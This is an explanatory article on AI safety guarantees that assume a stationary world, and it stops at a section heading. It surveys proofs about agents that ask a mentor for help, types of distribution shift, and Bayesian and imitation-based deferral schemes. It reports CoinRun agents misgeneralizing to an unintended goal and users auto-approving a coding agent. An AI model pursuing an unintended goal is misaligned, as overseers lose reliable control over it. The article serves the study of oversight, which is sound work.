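# AI safety guarantees that assume a stationary world

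## What a safety guarantee promises and what it holds fixed

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a bound on how often, or how badly, the system will fail, together with the assumptions under which the bound is valid. Researchers prove some of these bounds mathematically and support others with statistics from tests. One family of proofs covers agents, which are systems that act repeatedly and learn as they go, that can ask a supervisor (a trusted human or another trusted system) what to do. These proofs show that the agent can behave nearly as well as its supervisor while asking for help less and less often. Each proof also assumes that something is stationary, meaning that its rules or probabilities do not change over time. This may be how the supervisor decides, how the environment works, or the mix of situations the agent meets. The choice of what to treat as stationary matters most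 when the world changes after the agent has nearly stopped asking for help.

A guarantee therefore has the form "if these conditions hold, failures stay below this level". If a condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, though the system may still work. A phone's water resistance rating is the same kind of promise. Apple's listing for its foldable iPhone Duo, which 9to5Google quotes, rates it for six metres of water for up to 30 minutes under controlled laboratory conditions. A footnote adds that the resistance is not permanent and might decrease with normal wear. If an old phone with worn seals leaks at one metre, the laboratory result is still true but no longer applies to that phone.

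Even the strictest methods give conditional guarantees. Formal verification, which means proving that a system or a piece of code meets a precise specification, gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guarantee as an assurance, in the strongest case a proof, that a system meets a safety specification relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the environment behaves. Under this definition, builders are meant to include every relevant future effect in the model and to err on the side of caution where they can. The guarantee therefore covers only the changes they foresee. Present methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable current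 systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so whether a guarantee would survive unforeseen change is not yet a practical question for them. The existing proofs are mostly about simplified agents.

### The terms in the proofs

A hospital robot, for example, might carry medicines between wards and be able to call a nurse when it is unsure. The nurse is the mentor, and each call is a query that reveals what the nurse would do in the robot's current situation. A **policy** specifies an action for every situation, such as waiting when a fire door is closed. With three situations and two possible actions in each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. The **environment** is everything outside the robot that determines what it meets next.

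Researchers usually describe an environment as a **Markov decision process**, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each choice, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. If the robot pushes on through a crowded corridor, it might reach the ward with probability 0.9 and get stuck with probability 0.1, whatever happened an hour earlier. In the standard version, these probabilities also stay the same over time. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) calls this assumption unrealistic for many real problems.

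Data are **independent and identically distributed** (i.i.d.) when every item comes from the same probability distribution and no item affects another, as with repeated rolls of one die. If the robot fails in 10 of 1,000 i.i.d. test deliveries, 1% is a sensible estimate of its failure rate over the next 1,000. The test is little help in predicting that rate if the next deliveries take place in a new wing with narrower doors.

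**Regret** is the gap between the agent's performance and that of a reference policy. If the nurse would complete 990 of 1,000 deliveries and the robot completes 970, its regret is 20. The reference is usually the best possible policy, but *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the mentor, here the nurse, who may be imperfect. Low regret then means that the robot does about as well as the nurse, even if the nurse is careless.

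Regret is **sublinear** when it grows more slowly than the number of time steps. If an agent's regret is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, its average regret per step has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, although the total has risen tenfold. A falling average is little reassurance if each unit of regret is a crash. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of getting through each step safely. A 0.9999 chance per step leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps. They want the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the planned run gets longer.

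**Realizability** is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose the robot has ten candidate rules for what the nurse does, follows one that has not yet failed, and learns the nurse's answer each time. If one of the ten is right, the robot can be wrong at most nine times, because every error eliminates a rule. If the nurse follows a rule outside the ten, the robot may run out of candidates. Realizability can also implicitly require stationarity, because a nurse who uses rule 3 until June and rule 8 afterwards fits none of the ten, even though both rules are on the list.

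### Why designers let supervision taper

Agents are usually built to save an expert's time, which is expensive. Suppose that each answer takes the nurse one minute. If the robot asks a question at every one of a million steps, answering takes almost 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work. Answering 10,000 questions takes 167 hours, about a month. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that oversight of commercial agents can be costly and can undermine the autonomy that makes these products valuable.

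Frequent requests for approval may not add much safety. Review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have both named "approval fatigue" as a weakness, meaning that people get used to the prompts and approve without looking. The same document considers it impossible for humans to approve every action in long chains of work, and recommends relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable, but it also assumes a stationary world, because a good record is a reason to check less only to the extent that the future resembles the period in which the agent earned it.

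Less checking is an explicit goal of the theory. Plaut and colleagues require that the agent "become self-sufficient", meaning that its total number of queries grows sublinearly with the number of steps. The query rate, the share of steps on which the agent asks, then goes to zero. For example, an agent that makes 1,000 queries in its first 10,000 steps and 10,000 in its first million has average query rates of 10% and 1%. Both totals fit a curve of ten times the square root of the number of steps. An agent on that curve never stops asking altogether, but the averages overstate how often it still asks, because they include the early period when it asked more. At step one million it asks only about once in 200 steps, and at step one hundred million about once in 2,000.

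People can also come to supervise an AI less out of habit, without a theorem to justify it. The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

### Four things that can change

The distribution of inputs, p(x), can change while p(y|x), the distribution of the correct response y to a given input x, stays the same. For example, a hospital robot meets more stretchers in the corridors in winter, but the nurse still wants it to stop for every one. This is usually called covariate shift, though *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey on monitoring changing environments, also uses "virtual drift". It doesn't harm an agent that already knows the right response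 to every input, but an agent that has learned only the common cases may respond wrongly when rare ones become common.

The correct response to an input can change even when the input looks the same. Suppose ward 7 becomes an isolation ward. Its door looks the same, but the robot's right action has changed from "go in" to "hand over outside". This is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of correct responses given the input, which researchers call real drift or concept drift. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) gives the example of consumer behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic. If p(x), the distribution of inputs, has stayed the same, the robot cannot discover the change by studying its inputs. It needs an answer from the nurse or a visible failure.

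These two kinds of change can be hard to distinguish. Influenza, for example, is more common in some seasons than in others, a case that *Active learning for data streams* also mentions. Suppose 80% of flu patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 2% of all patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. When 20% have flu, the probability is 67%. The best guess about a coughing patient changes from no flu to flu, even though the disease and its symptoms have stayed the same.

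The effects of an agent's actions can change. Suppose cleaners switch to a new floor wax, and a braking command that used to stop a robot in half a metre now takes a metre. In a Markov decision process, this is a change in the transition function. Similarly, the same traffic signal in the same state can have different results as the surrounding traffic changes. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* warns that controllers with no explicit way of handling this may keep forgetting and relearning, and run badly for long periods. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, explains that rewards can also change, alone or together with transitions, and so can what the agent observes and which actions it has available.

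A safety guarantee may assume that the agent itself stays the same. But a hospital might reassign its delivery robot to cleaning. The building is the same, but the robot now meets a different mix of situations, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classes as an "agent-centric" shift. A software update may change the agent more deeply, and an agent that improves itself changes all the time, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next. Risk assessments for self-improving agents need to treat them as a "moving target", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it.

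"Drift" means change over time in the inputs, the correct responses or the effects of actions. It can be abrupt, like the change in ward 7's status, or too gradual to notice from one day to the next.

### Change from outside and change that the system causes

An exogenous shift would have happened without the AI system, while an endogenous shift is caused by the system's own actions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) illustrates both with hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs, so that shift is exogenous. A model that sorts arriving patients by urgency may alter when and how people arrive, which is an endogenous change in the inputs. A model that predicts which patients will need readmission can change which predictions are correct. If staff follow up with the high-risk patients and the follow-up works, people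 with the same characteristics as before no longer come back, so a prediction that was right when the model made it looks wrong afterwards.

Designers often leave out this second source. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes content recommendation as a standard case, in which the algorithms treat their data as i.i.d. even though the content they show changes users' tastes or drives some users away.

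A Markov decision process allows an agent to affect its surroundings, since actions are supposed to lead to new states. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calls this influence "endogeneity" and uses "exogeneity" for rewards and transition probabilities that vary independently of what the agent does. When the robot pushes a trolley aside, it changes only the state, but if staff come to expect the robot and start leaving trolleys in its way, the transition probabilities for "drive down the corridor" change. Counting the staff's habits as part of the state could keep those probabilities fixed, but a proof that assumes the agent observes the full state would then not apply to a robot that sees only corridors.

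### Which changes a given proof covers

A guarantee can hold under one of these changes and fail under another. In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, an adversary may choose each new input based on everything that has happened so far, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. The payoffs of actions may also vary between steps, within limits. The mentor, however, "has a fixed policy". The robot's guarantee would therefore still hold during a winter full of stretchers, but not after the nurse changed the rule for ward 7. The 2025 result by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to Markov decision processes with one transition function for the whole run, so it would not cover the new floor wax either.

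The researchers state these assumptions openly. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) lists stationarity as a numbered assumption and explains that classical learning algorithms cannot find the best policy without it. Plaut and colleagues list several limitations, including that the agent must observe the state completely, measure perfectly how similar two states are, and know in advance the class of policies that contains the mentor's. They add that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because an untried action might lead to lasting success or to disaster, and an agent with no other information cannot tell which.

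A safety guarantee can mislead when people repeat the result without its conditions. In a similar case involving phones, Italy's competition authority found that Apple's advertisements for several iPhones did not make clear that their water resistance depended on specific conditions, such as laboratory tests in still, pure water (AGCM, 2020). It fined the company €10 million (Euronews, 2020). With proofs, a single word can mislead. The 2025 abstract by Plaut and colleagues describes an agent that does well in an "unknown" environment, which a hurried reader could take to include a changing one. Here, "unknown" means that the agent starts without knowing the rules, which then stay the same for the whole run.

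## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

Most proofs about agents that learn by trial and error assume the agent can recover from any error. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption and instead let the agent ask a mentor for help. Their 2025 paper extended the result from avoiding disaster to performing well on the whole task. Both papers are useful for studying the stationarity assumption because they allow a lot of change in some parts of the model and none in others.

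### The Heaven or Hell problem

In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose once between two unmarked doors. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0. The agent can't leave either room, so it can't correct a wrong choice. If the mentor would have chosen Heaven and the agent chooses Hell, its regret over 1,000 steps is 999. An agent that guesses has an expected regret of about 500, and doubling the length of the run doubles the expected regret, so no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret on this problem. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) has an almost identical example, with one starting state and two final ones, and attributes the failure to the agent visiting the starting state only once, whatever it does.

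Most learning theory excludes irreversible errors by assumption. Some proofs assume that the agent is periodically reset to the start, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent stuck where every action is equally bad then counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues argue that these approaches do not suit surgical robots or self-driving cars, which cannot make up for a fatal error however well they perform afterwards.

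A mentor who knows what is behind the doors solves the problem with one answer. Plaut and colleagues found only two earlier regret guarantees for agents with outside help in such environments. Both assume a finite number of states, so in a long enough run the agent can ask about every one. In the real world, an agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it cannot compile a complete list of answers.

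### Borrowing answers from similar situations

The agent therefore has to apply what the mentor said in one situation to others like it. Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot to wait when a stretcher is 3 metres away. Waiting is probably also safe when the stretcher is 3.1 metres away. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption **local generalization**. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in situation s, and μₜ(s, a) for the chance of getting through step t without catastrophe after taking action a in situation s. The assumption is that for some constant L, every pair of situations s and s′ and every step t,

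|μₜ(s, m(s)) − μₜ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety, in the present situation s, between the action the mentor would take in s and the action the mentor would take in s′. The right side is L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.01, using the mentor's action from s′ lowers the chance of getting through the step by at most 0.005.

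The distance is between two lists of n numbers, one for each situation, which record features such as the robot's position, its speed and the crowding in the corridor. Whether the assumption holds depends on the description. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, describing size as a single number would violate the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to know how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about, not L or the description itself.

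Some assumption of this sort is necessary. The 2024 paper gives an example in which inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the mentor takes a special action only inside one short interval, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. If the interval is one of 10,000 equal sections and the agent can ask about only 1,000 of them, it has a 90% chance of never finding the right one. In a million steps, it will receive about 100 inputs from that section. As the run gets longer, any agent whose number of questions grows sublinearly becomes almost certain to fail in the worst case, even though the mentor follows a very simple kind of policy.

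### The algorithm

The agent starts with a class of policies that is supposed to contain the mentor's. It reduces this class to a finite list of representative candidates and gives them all equal weight. It also keeps a store of the mentor's answers, which is empty at first. The 2025 paper spells out a version for two possible actions, such as "wait" and "go". On each step:

1. The agent observes the situation and proposes an action at random, in proportion to the weight of the candidates that favour it. If candidates with 80% of the weight favour "wait", it proposes "wait" with probability 0.8.
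2. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that situation is farther away than a threshold ε, or there isn't one, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.
3. If a stored situation lies within ε, the agent takes the action it proposed.
4. With probability k/T, where T is the planned number of steps and k is a budget of random questions, the agent uses the mentor's answer to update its candidates, asking for it if it hasn't already done so. It multiplies the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor by about 0.37 and rescales the weights.

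In step 2, a stored "wait" from a nearly identical situation doesn't count as support for "go". In step 4, if the situation looks familiar, the agent has already settled on its own action before it gets the answer to a random question, so the answer improves only later choices.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance test limits the risk each mistake adds. When the agent doesn't ask and acts differently than the mentor would, it still takes an action that the mentor chose in a situation at most ε away, so local generalization limits the added risk to L × ε. The total extra risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L × ε.

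The number of mistakes depends on how complicated the class of policies is. One measure is the **VC dimension**, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The rules "wait if the corridor is more than c% full", for all values of c, have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule waits at one level of crowding and goes at a higher one. A stricter measure is the **Littlestone dimension**, the number of mistakes that a hypothetical adversary who picks the hardest cases can force on even the best deterministic learner. It is infinite for the corridor rules, because the adversary can keep choosing the middle of the range still in doubt and making the learner's guess wrong.

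If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the proof covers inputs that an adversary chooses freely. If only the VC dimension is finite, the adversary must be "smooth". It chooses a probability distribution for each input, and no set of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. If σ is 0.1, situations that make up 1% of the reference distribution can make up at most 10% of the adversary's. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of order (T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension. In the Littlestone case, d is the Littlestone dimension and the 1/σ term disappears. The factor T/k appears because an agent that checks itself on one step in ten makes about ten mistakes for each one it learns from.

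### How many questions, and how much risk

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Multiplying the number of mistakes by the extra risk from each gives a total extra risk of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to factors for L, d, σ and the logarithm of T, which goes to zero as T grows. The number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again up to further factors, so it grows sublinearly in T.

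The following table ignores constants and the further factors. The last column gives 1/εⁿ, the scale of the number of additional questions that the distance test may trigger.

| Dimensions (n) | Planned steps (T) | Threshold (ε) | Random questions (k) | Share of steps | Distance questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 10 billion | 1% | 100 million |
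| 10 | 1 million | 0.285 | about 534,000 | 53% | about 285,000 |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 0.081 | about 285 billion | 28% | about 81 billion |

The total risk can go to zero as the planned length T grows, but it doesn't fall as time passes within a run, because risks the agent has already taken still count. With n = 2, an agent that expects to run for a trillion steps uses a threshold 100 times stricter than one that expects to run for a million, and it asks 100,000 times as many random questions. It is more cautious from the first step, so its total risk over the whole run is on a scale of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the shorter run.

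These results describe very long runs, and the table omits large factors. If L, d, σ and the hidden constant are all 1, then for n = 2 and a million steps, the bound on the total extra risk is about 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1% only for runs of more than 10²² steps, which would take over 300 trillion years at one step per second. With ten dimensions, it also takes about that many steps for the random questions to fall to 10% of steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. This is because covering a space of many dimensions takes so many questions. They suggest starting the agent with existing data so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

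The 2024 algorithm is similar but asks more questions in exchange for slightly lower risk. Over T steps in n dimensions, its number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), or about 251,000 for a million steps in two dimensions. Its risk is on a scale of 0.06 instead of 0.1.

### From avoiding disaster to doing the job

A robot that never leaves its charging bay avoids most disasters but delivers no medicine, so a useful agent must also earn reward. The 2025 paper shows that the same algorithm, unmodified, earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in a Markov decision process. The proof splits the regret into what the agent loses by ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached and what it loses by choosing worse actions in the situations it does reach.

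Only the choice of actions resembles the problem the algorithm already solves. But the agent never observes rewards or probabilities of catastrophe, so its behaviour cannot depend on how catastrophe is defined. The safety bound therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions under which a "catastrophe" is, roughly, failing to reach the situations that the mentor's action would lead to. The bound then limits how far the agent's path can diverge from the mentor's, so staying in the charging bay no longer counts as safe if the nurse would have left it.

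This step also requires local generalization to hold for the transition function. In situation s, taking the mentor's action for s′ instead of the mentor's action for s must change the probabilities of the next states by at most L × ‖s − s′‖. The regret is then at most about T times the total extra risk, so it is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same as the number of questions. With two dimensions, a million steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss is on the order of 0.1 per step. Plaut and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, think this may be the first formal proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

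### When the agent has to keep asking

Local generalization is not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm either asks a number of questions that grows in proportion to the number of steps or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the agent knows L and all its future inputs in advance, and even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

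The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which of two actions is right there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly dangerous in the middle. Each answer is useless outside its own section. Take a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and an agent that can ask 1,000 questions:

- At least 9,000 sections never get a question. They contain about 900,000 of the inputs, and the agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 of these.
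- A wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average.
- The risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of surviving the run is about e^(−11), or roughly 1 in 77,000. The mentor survives with certainty.

The danger on any one step is tiny, and an agent that measured success by its average performance would do very well here. The agent fails because it makes hundreds of thousands of errors and they are irreversible. The argument works only if the number of sections lies between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each error would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have a reasonable chance of surviving. Since the number of sections grows with T, so does the VC dimension of the policies that the mentor might have. This result doesn't apply to the positive theorem, which assumes that the dimension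 is finite and that the agent knows the class.

The guarantees are much better for simple policies in one dimension. The 2024 paper has a separate algorithm for mentors who switch between actions only a few times along a line, as in the corridor rules. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it visits, and reuses the answer. After it has used an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half for which it has no answer. The bound for this algorithm has explicit constants. For a corridor rule with L = 1 and a million steps, one choice of settings requires at most about 158,000 questions and limits the total extra risk to 0.4%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, despite the infinite Littlestone dimension, because mistakes close to the point where the mentor switches add very little risk.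 The useless figure of 1.5 for two dimensions is therefore partly due to the generality of that result, and doesn't show that asking for help is a bad idea.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

The algorithm has to measure distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has. Even a perfect measurement would mislead an agent that observes only part of the situation. A robot that can't see round a corner might treat two corridors as identical when only one has a child in it. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation to reduce the class of policies to a list of candidates.

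Experiments suggest that recognizing unfamiliar situations is the hard part of asking for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested agents in the video game CoinRun. The agent is supposed to collect a coin, but it learns a different goal that matches collecting the coin only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so the agent would not have recognized a change involving the coin as unfamiliar.

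In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when an agent should hand control to a simulated expert. The agents had mastered one set of tasks and then faced altered ones, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot manipulation. No method came first in more than three environments, and handing over at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. One method used a neural network to flag situations far from the centre of the training data. Simple scores based on the agent's confidence in its actions did significantly better than this method in 10 of the 19 environments.

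These results don't contradict the proof, because the distance that a neural network learns is not the ideal distance in the theorem. But they make it doubtful that anyone could supply that ideal distance. The tests also consisted of separate episodes, and Danesh and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent works continuously in a changing environment.

### What stays fixed

The guarantee covers shifts in the inputs, even adversarial ones if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If winter fills the corridors with stretchers and the robot has no stored answers close enough, the distance test makes it ask for help again. The bound on the number of questions grows with the size of the region that the inputs cover, so new territory requires more questions but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

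Plaut and colleagues point out that because the mentor's policy stays the same, local generalization limits how much the danger of an action can vary. At every step, the mentor's action for one situation must remain nearly as safe as the mentor's action for a similar one. If the fixed policy becomes dangerous, the agent may cause harm by following it and still incur no regret, since the mentor would have done no better.

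The adversary chooses the mentor's policy at the start, and the policy cannot change afterwards. The algorithm depends on this in two ways. First, stored answers never expire, so an answer from step 100 counts as much at step 900,000 as it did at first. Adding the date to the description of each situation would make old answers less similar to new situations, but it would also add a dimension and require new questions. Second, the bound on mistakes assumes realizability, meaning that one policy in the class matches the mentor on every step, and no policy can do so if the nurse changes the rule for ward 7.

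Learning theory has bounds for cases in which no candidate matches perfectly. They compare the learner with the best single candidate in hindsight, and the regret typically grows like the square root of T instead of the logarithm of T. Plaut and colleagues explain that these bounds are too weak to yield sublinear regret in their Markov decision processes. Even if the bounds were strong enough, the best single candidate might be a poor guide after the rules changed.

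In the result for Markov decision processes, the fixed transition function generates every state after the first, so the adversary can no longer choose each input separately. The theorem would allow a change of floor wax only if the state description included the wax from the start.

Related guarantees assume that a different part of the problem is fixed. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study an agent that imitates an expert whose answers are noisy. The agent asks the expert for help when its preference for one action over the others is too weak, given its uncertainty about the expert. Their theorem allows an adversary to change the transition rules, but it assumes that the expert's answers come from "a fixed model unknown to the learner". The agent also starts afresh in each episode, so, unlike in Heaven or Hell,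 a bad action cannot ruin the rest of the run.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor but still assumes a stationary world. The inputs must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the rewards must follow one fixed function apart from random noise. The agent has a safe option of doing nothing and a ready-made policy that works in familiar situations. It experiments only where the situation is not too unfamiliar and its evidence doesn't already show that the policy is harmful. The paper also proves that without a mentor, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if all inputs are far from familiar situations.

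### How the questions thin out

"Becoming self-sufficient" describes only the questions triggered by the distance test, which become rarer if the agent stays in the same region, because its store fills up. The agent asks random questions at the same rate, k/T per step, throughout the run. For example, an agent with n = 2 and a planned run of a million steps has a 10% chance of asking one on step 10 and still a 10% chance on step 900,000. The rate is lower only for agents with longer planned runs.

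An agent that doesn't know how long it will run can use a standard method called the doubling trick. It plans for a short run, then repeatedly starts again with a plan twice as long. Plaut and colleagues mention this trick as a way to avoid having to know the run length, T. With two dimensions, each doubling reduces the random rate by about 11%, for example from 10% in a run of a million steps to 8.9% in the next run of two million. But the trick weakens the guarantee about total risk. The risk from the early runs remains, so the total can no longer go to zero as the agent continues. If each run's risk is proportional to T^(−1/6), all the runs together have about nine times the risk of the first one, so a cautious designer would make the first run very long.

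The theory also permits an agent that stops asking for help. The 2024 paper proves that a designer can cap the number of questions and the total extra risk will still go to zero as T grows. If the agent would ask g questions on average, a suitable cap is √(gT). With an average of 10 billion questions in a trillion steps, the cap is 100 billion, and the agent has at most a 10% chance of reaching it. If it does, it acts alone for the rest of the run, even in situations that its distance test marks as unfamiliar.

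## Bayesian agents that stop asking when their hypotheses agree

A hospital robot can also decide when to ask by comparing hypotheses about the nurse. If every plausible hypothesis implies that she would wait at this door, the robot can wait without calling her. If the hypotheses disagree, it asks, and her answer counts against those that predicted a different one. A Bayesian agent does this with probabilities, starting with a **prior**, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any evidence. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the **posterior**. As evidence accumulates, the hypotheses that keep much weight tend to agree, so the agent asks less often. It needs no measure of the distance between situations, and most of the proofs about such agents allow the world to change.

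### Delegating unless every hypothesis permits the action

An early proof of this kind, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), still assumes a stationary world. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the mentor. The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and always has some chance of taking the best action. The agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while, and then samples again. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it hasn't discarded as too improbable. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take this action here, the agent lets the mentor act instead. If none does, and the true hypothesis is among them, the action is safe because the mentor might take it too.

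Kosoy's agent discounts the future, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is slightly below 1. An agent with γ = 0.9999 looks about 1/(1 − γ) = 10,000 steps ahead. Ignoring constants, its regret grows like the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of questions it asks over an infinite run grows like the 1/4 power. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10. The ignored constants include a factor of N^1.5 for N hypotheses, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses.

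The environment in this proof is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and a fixed transition function. The mentor's policy is also fixed, and there are finitely many hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues point out that computing a posterior is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite number of hypotheses.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dropped the Markov assumption by letting their agent consider world-models in which the next observation can depend on the whole history. They note that in a non-stationary environment, seeing the mentor take an action in some state once doesn't show that the action is still safe there. An agent whose stored answers never expire doesn't account for this.

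The agent selects world-models in order of posterior weight until they cover a fixed share of the total, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case reward among these models. This pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so a mentor does the exploring. On each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from the posterior. If the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled world than the agent's worst-case estimate plus a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act.

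An agent that explores alone risks destroying itself. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore enough to become optimal in every computable environment. They proved that, unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, such an agent eventually makes every possible event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible to bring about.

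The safety proof for the pessimistic agent considers an event that has never happened, such as the robot opening the door to the roof. One of the agent's hypotheses matches the true environment until that door opens, then predicts zero reward forever. While the door stays shut, this hypothesis predicts as well as the truth does, so no evidence can reduce its weight relative to the truth. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the hypothesis remains in its worst-case set, and opening the door has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

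Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, the agent is never the first to cause such an event, if a program can check for the event with limited time and memory. The designers don't have to list the events they are worried about. The probability of asking also goes to zero, but the proof gives no rate, so this could take a week or a million years.

### Imitating the mentor

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, removed rewards from the problem. Their agent tries only to act as the mentor would, and it has a finite bound on how much it asks. It starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, one of which must be the mentor's. After a history h, the weight of a candidate π is

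w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × the product of π's probabilities for the mentor's actions,

where the product covers only the steps on which the mentor acted. The agent learns nothing about the mentor from steps on which it acted alone.

The agent next selects a "top set" of candidates to take seriously. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For every action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor chooses:

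θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | h),

where the minimum is over the top set and the sum is over all actions a. Suppose the robot has three candidates for the nurse's policy:

| Candidate | Weight | Probability of "wait" | Probability of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If α is 0.05, the top set contains A and B but not C, whose weight is 1% of the total. The minimums are 0.5 for "wait" and 0.2 for "go", so the robot takes those actions with those probabilities and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If α is 0.005, the top set also includes C, so the minimum for "wait" drops to 0.1 and the probability of asking rises to 0.7.

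Because the agent takes the minimum, it is never more likely than the mentor to choose an action on its own, provided the mentor's true policy is in the top set. Including the steps on which it asks, its probability of taking any action is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's. If A is the nurse's true policy, for example, the robot goes with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, or 1.3 times the nurse's 0.2.

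The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w, where w is the true policy's prior weight. A designer should therefore set α a few orders of magnitude below w. A smaller α makes the agent safer, but it also makes the agent ask more often, because the top set holds more candidates that can disagree.

### How often the imitator asks

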